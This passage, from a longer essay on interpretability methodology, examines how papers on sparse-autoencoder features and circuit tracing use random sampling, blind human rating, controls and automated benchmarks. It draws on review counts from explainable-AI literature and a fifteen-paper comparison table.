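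The three labels could all be true, because texts about PRC2 are also scientific texts, but they imply very different patterns of activation. o4-mini's label is far too narrow if the feature activates on all kinds of science, while Gemini's is true but nearly useless if the feature activates only on PRC2. Examples from the whole activation range, together with texts on other scientific subjects, would show which label fits best. Neuronpedia does name the model and method behind each label, so readers can see that the labels are attempts at a description and not established facts.

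Labels are hard to check when the examples are missing. A saved copy of another Neuronpedia entry has a label about detailed descriptions and analyses, a list of promoted tokens and a firing rate of 0.312%, but shows "No Known Activations". A feature with that rate fires about 3,100 times in every million tokens, so examples must exist. The page may simply have failed to load. Even so, researchers who rely on a website for evidence should also deposit the data in a permanent archive, in case the website changes or closes.

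### Closed models

When a company keeps its model private, a browser can show only texts the company has already run through the model. Outsiders can't test their own sentences, which rules out most searches for missed cases. Templeton and colleagues say Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. They don't report its size, leave the units off some plots, and use a simplified way of dividing text into tokens. They also left out links to examples for one harm-related feature because the texts were unpleasant.

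Some of these limits are hard to avoid. Publishing the feature directions, for instance, would reveal the width of the model's layers, since each direction has one number per dimension. But a company could publish each feature's nearest neighbours and how similar they are without releasing the directions. That would have been enough for the first step of a proper audit of the 22 safety features. The company could also run every feature on a public text collection and release the activations, or accept a limited number of test sentences from outside researchers and return the results.

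## How often papers follow these practices

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on features use random samples, blind raters or controls. The nearest counts come from explainable AI (XAI), the wider field of methods for making a model's behaviour understandable to people. These counts give some idea of how often authors go beyond a few convincing examples.

### Counts from explainable AI

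*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, including 312 that introduced an explanation method. A third of these 312 relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable and that the authors may have picked. Of the 312, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

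Two newer counts found fewer tests with people. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts in a large database, then read the 253 papers that used terms suggesting a test with people.

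| Review | Papers counted | Period | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences | 2023–2025 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 found by keyword | About a decade | 0.7% |

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because the search missed human studies that weren't described in the expected words in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues argue that the rate would be only 7% even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten. But the other two reviews, which covered different sets of papers, found rates about 16 and 31 times the 0.7%. A more useful result is that 46% of the 237 relevant papers containing terms that suggested a test with people did not include one.

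The fall from 22% to 11% may not be real either, because the choice of venues could explain much of it. The older review included CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language technology conference. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about 2025 papers from these conferences, 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers reported user studies.

Using a language model to classify papers adds uncertainty. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 70% to 96%. A 12% error rate could greatly inflate the estimate for a rare practice. If the model wrongly answered yes for 12% of the papers without a user study, it would report a rate of 12% even if no paper had one. It was probably more accurate than that on such a simple question, but 25 answers spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm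 it.

None of these figures applies to work on features. A user study typically tests whether an explanation helps someone, such as a doctor using a diagnostic model, whereas a blind rating measures whether a unit responds to one concept. A paper that reports an SAE's reconstruction error could count as having a quantitative evaluation even if it shows only eight hand-picked features, while one that prints 30 random features without scoring them could count as anecdotal. The oldest review also ends before researchers began using SAEs widely on language models. Of the 617 newer papers, 31% concern concept-based explanations, a group that includes SAEs, but the published results don't give a separate user-study rate for them.

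### A review and an audit of mechanistic interpretability

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picking and missing baselines among the obstacles to evaluating work in the field. They write that papers often report results on carefully selected examples and may omit failures. They also find that many papers don't adequately compare a new method with simple alternatives, such as single neurons or random activations.

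They give no counts, so this is informed opinion about a continuing problem. Their recommended protocol includes a discussion of failure cases and baselines such as random directions and neurons, but not random samples of features or blind raters. A paper could therefore follow every step and still leave readers unsure what a typical feature looks like.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, show how one could count the papers that follow a reporting practice, although they studied a different practice from the ones covered here. They checked whether papers that make causal claims about parts of a model state the assumptions behind those claims. They wrote a four-question rubric, which one person applied to ten papers, and published the evidence for each decision so that others could challenge it. In a second round, two people separately coded 30 papers.

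No paper in either round was found to have a section devoted to these assumptions, but this is weak evidence about the wider literature. The researchers chose the first ten papers deliberately, and even in a random sample of ten, finding none would be consistent with a true rate of up to 28%. For 30 papers the limit drops to 11%, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally show whether the main text has such a section.

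The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions (κ = 0.26). One difficulty was deciding whether to count informal remarks about limitations. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their audit can't estimate how common the problem is.

An audit of random sampling, blind rating and the other practices could avoid most of these weaknesses:

1. List every paper from certain venues and years that interprets neurons or features.
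2. Draw 100 of them at random.
3. Write a definition of each practice, with examples of borderline cases.
4. Have two people read the full text and appendices of each paper separately.
5. Report the rate for each practice, with its confidence interval and the coders' agreement.

If 30 of the 100 papers used blind ratings, the interval would run from 22% to 40%. Reading that many papers would be manageable. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests an automated system for evaluating interpretability research, human judges took an average of 2.2 hours per task, including reproducing code. At that pace, two coders could each cover all 100 papers in 440 hours combined, and reading for five practices should be much faster. The automated system could help, but human experts in that study found 20 issues it missed.

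### Fifteen papers compared

Until someone runs such an audit, individual papers can at least show which practices tend to go together. The table below covers 15 papers from 2020 to 2026. Thirteen appear in earlier sections, mostly because they used or tested one of the practices. The other two are influential papers from OpenAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduces a way to follow the steps a model takes to reach its output on a particular prompt.

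This selection rule favours papers that use the practices, so the table is not an estimate of how common they are.

A paper gets a "yes" for random sampling if its authors scored every unit. It gets a "partly" for blind rating if people took a test with a correct answer instead of judging directly whether units were clear. Controls include neurons, random weights and rival designs. "Not stated" means the paper may or may not have followed the practice.

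| Paper | Random sample | Blind human rating | Inputs beyond the top | Control | Public browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 2020 (academic) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021 (Google) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not stated |
| *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023 (OpenAI) | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
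| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 (academic) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Not stated |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Gated SAEs, 2024 (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not stated |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 (Anthropic) | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
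| Kissane and colleagues, 2024 (independent) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues on JumpReLU SAEs, 2024 (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 (Transluce) | Yes | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Heap and colleagues, 2025 (academic) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Not stated |
| *Circuit Tracing*, 2025 (Anthropic) | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly |
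| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 (academic) | Yes | No | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

Nearly all the papers in this group use random samples. These take almost no effort to draw, and anyone who scores features automatically has to choose which ones to score. Only five papers clearly used blind human ratings, all between 2021 and 2024, and only *Towards Monosemanticity* has a "yes" in every column.

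Gao and colleagues followed several of these practices but still did not measure the typical feature. They calculated automated explanation scores for 400 random features from each of several GPT-2 SAEs and looked at random activations as well as the strongest ones. One feature they describe is active on about 20% of tokens. Its top examples are mostly highly repetitive text, such as lists of dates, but its random activations typically look unrelated.

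Some tests also had a control. Switching off one SAE feature in GPT-2 affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible output tokens, compared with 60% for one of the layer's original coordinates. This suggests that features have more focused effects, but it doesn't show that people would find them easier to understand.

Their statements about interpretability are much less precise. They write that most features in their GPT-2 SAEs seemed interpretable even on random activations, but that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They give no count for either. At two minutes per feature, one person could have rated 100 random features from each model in less than seven hours, and readers could have compared the two rates.

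### Success rates for case studies

*Circuit Tracing* fits the table poorly because its results include explanations of individual prompts. The method replaces the parts of a model that contain its neurons with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. It then draws an attribution graph, which shows the steps leading to the output. If the claim is that these graphs explain how a model works, the population is the prompts someone might want explained. The equivalent of an interpretability rate is the share of attempted prompts for which the graph gives a good explanation.

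Anthropic researchers who applied the method reported that its graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and said that the examples they highlighted were successes. At that rate, ten good case studies would require about 40 attempts, and a reader who saw only the ten could easily assume that the method usually works.

The figure is rough, and the researchers say that success is hard to quantify. Ten successes in 40 attempts would give a 95% interval of 14% to 40%. The researchers also chose the prompts and judged their own results. The success rate on ordinary prompts would be lower if they preferred prompts that looked promising, and higher if they preferred difficult ones. For a stronger test, researchers could draw prompts at random from a public collection, define success before tracing any of them, and publish every graph, including the failures.

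Outsiders can now run that test on some models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models and an interface on Neuronpedia for exploring the graphs. However, a success rate measured on an open model wouldn't necessarily apply to Anthropic's own models.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs a different kind of sample. It estimates how strongly a model's internal state at one point in a text promotes each token in its later output. Each direction it uses is already named by a token, so raters can judge whether the listed tokens make sense at randomly chosen prompts, positions and layers, rather than work out what an unnamed feature means.

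The choice of layers would affect the result considerably. Barez and colleagues report that the method is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its results are noisy in earlier layers, and in later ones they mostly repeat what the model is about to output. A success rate measured only in the middle layers would therefore apply only to those layers, and authors should say so.

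### The move to automated benchmarks

Language models now do much of the scoring. Tian and colleagues describe automated scoring as standard for explanations of both neurons and SAE features. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, combines these scores with reconstruction measures and practical tasks, such as removing gender bias from a classifier. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls SAEBench "now the standard benchmark for SAE evaluation".

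It is harder to show that automated scores have displaced human ratings. The table has only three papers from 2025 or 2026, and none of them clearly used blind human ratings. The XAI reviews mostly cover earlier papers and don't count ratings of features separately, so they can't be used to check this. Blind rating may also never have been common enough for automated scores to displace much of it. Some authors who now report automated scores might otherwise have reported no ratings at all.

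Some recent studies still involve people, often to check a language model's work, as in those by Paulo and Belrose, Liu and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues. Other papers, such as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, report only language models' ratings.

Benchmarks give authors less freedom to choose what readers see, because they apply the same procedure to every SAE and can score hundreds of random features with little effort. But they need controls as much as human ratings do, because the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built came close to trained ones on several standard tests.

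*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites that result alongside studies in which simpler methods outperformed SAEs. In one, ordinary logistic regression did better than SAE-based classifiers, including when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. In another, prompting a model steered it better than SAEs did. The paper takes these results as a sign that existing tests overstate how well SAEs perform on practical tasks. An SAE can therefore get the top score on a benchmark even if its features are unclear to people and another method would work better in practice.

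### Reasons for not using the practices

Several authors cite the work involved as an obstacle. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes human evaluation as a bottleneck and impractical for automated research, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* objects that manual interpretation doesn't scale to thousands of features. This is a good reason not to rate every feature, but rating a sample takes a few hours regardless of the dictionary's size.

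When researchers want to compare many SAEs, automated scoring is probably the better choice, with a human check on a smaller sample. Rating 100 features by hand from each of the 81 SAEs in the JumpReLU study would take 270 hours at two minutes per feature.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tries to save labour in another way, by testing whether an automated system can reproduce the explanations in six published studies of circuits. This requires no new human judgements, but it depends on the published explanations being right. Published studies are also likely to overrepresent behaviours that researchers managed to explain, so a system's score on them may not predict how well it would explain other behaviours.

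Human judgement is subjective, and it gives no statistical guarantee when a researcher looks through top-activating examples and stops after finding some good ones. Blind ratings of a random sample still involve judgement, but they allow a confidence interval for the interpretability rate. They can't show which of the unrated features are genuine, which is the problem *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* sets out to solve.

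Some people may not know how to follow these practices. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods, and 15 said that not knowing how to check the quality of explanations was a challenge. Only four had run a user study. The sample was small and few respondents worked on mechanistic interpretability, so the result is only suggestive for work on features. If people who work on features have the same problem, a short written procedure would help them more than another call for rigour.

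Page limits are a weaker excuse for hand-picking examples, because authors with room for only eight features can still choose them at random. Describing a random sample takes one or two sentences, and the sampled features can go in an appendix or online.

Authors may also consider the result too obvious to test. Suh and colleagues found papers that skipped human tests because the method was supposedly explainable by design, or because the explanations were in plain language. Relying on design alone is risky, since Elhage and colleagues later had doubts about SoLU, which was designed to make neurons easier to interpret. A fluent automated label can also be wrong.

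A better reason is that the paper's claim isn't about typical features. Gao and colleagues write that "typical features are not of particular interest", because researchers can search for the features that matter to a given behaviour. They quickly found one related to profanity in a GPT-2 SAE, and forcing it to negative values made the model swear much less. A random sample of unrelated features would add little to this. But the same paper also describes most of its GPT-2 features as seemingly interpretable, a claim the profanity feature doesn't support.

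Some researchers think usefulness is a better test than interpretability ratings. Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to measure whether explanations help people with specific tasks, such as debugging a model. They mainly criticize methods that promise practical help, not research into how models work. If someone offers SAE features as a debugging tool, showing that people find more bugs with them is more convincing than a high interpretability rate. The test should also compare SAEs with the simplest alternative, since simple methods have beaten them on some tasks.

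However, success on a task doesn't show that a feature's label is correct, and one of the partly random SAEs did about as well as a fully trained one on an editing test. Authors can also pick favourable tasks just as they pick favourable features, and Barez and colleagues count this as cherry-picking. Researchers who cite usefulness as evidence should choose the tasks before seeing any results and report the results for every task.
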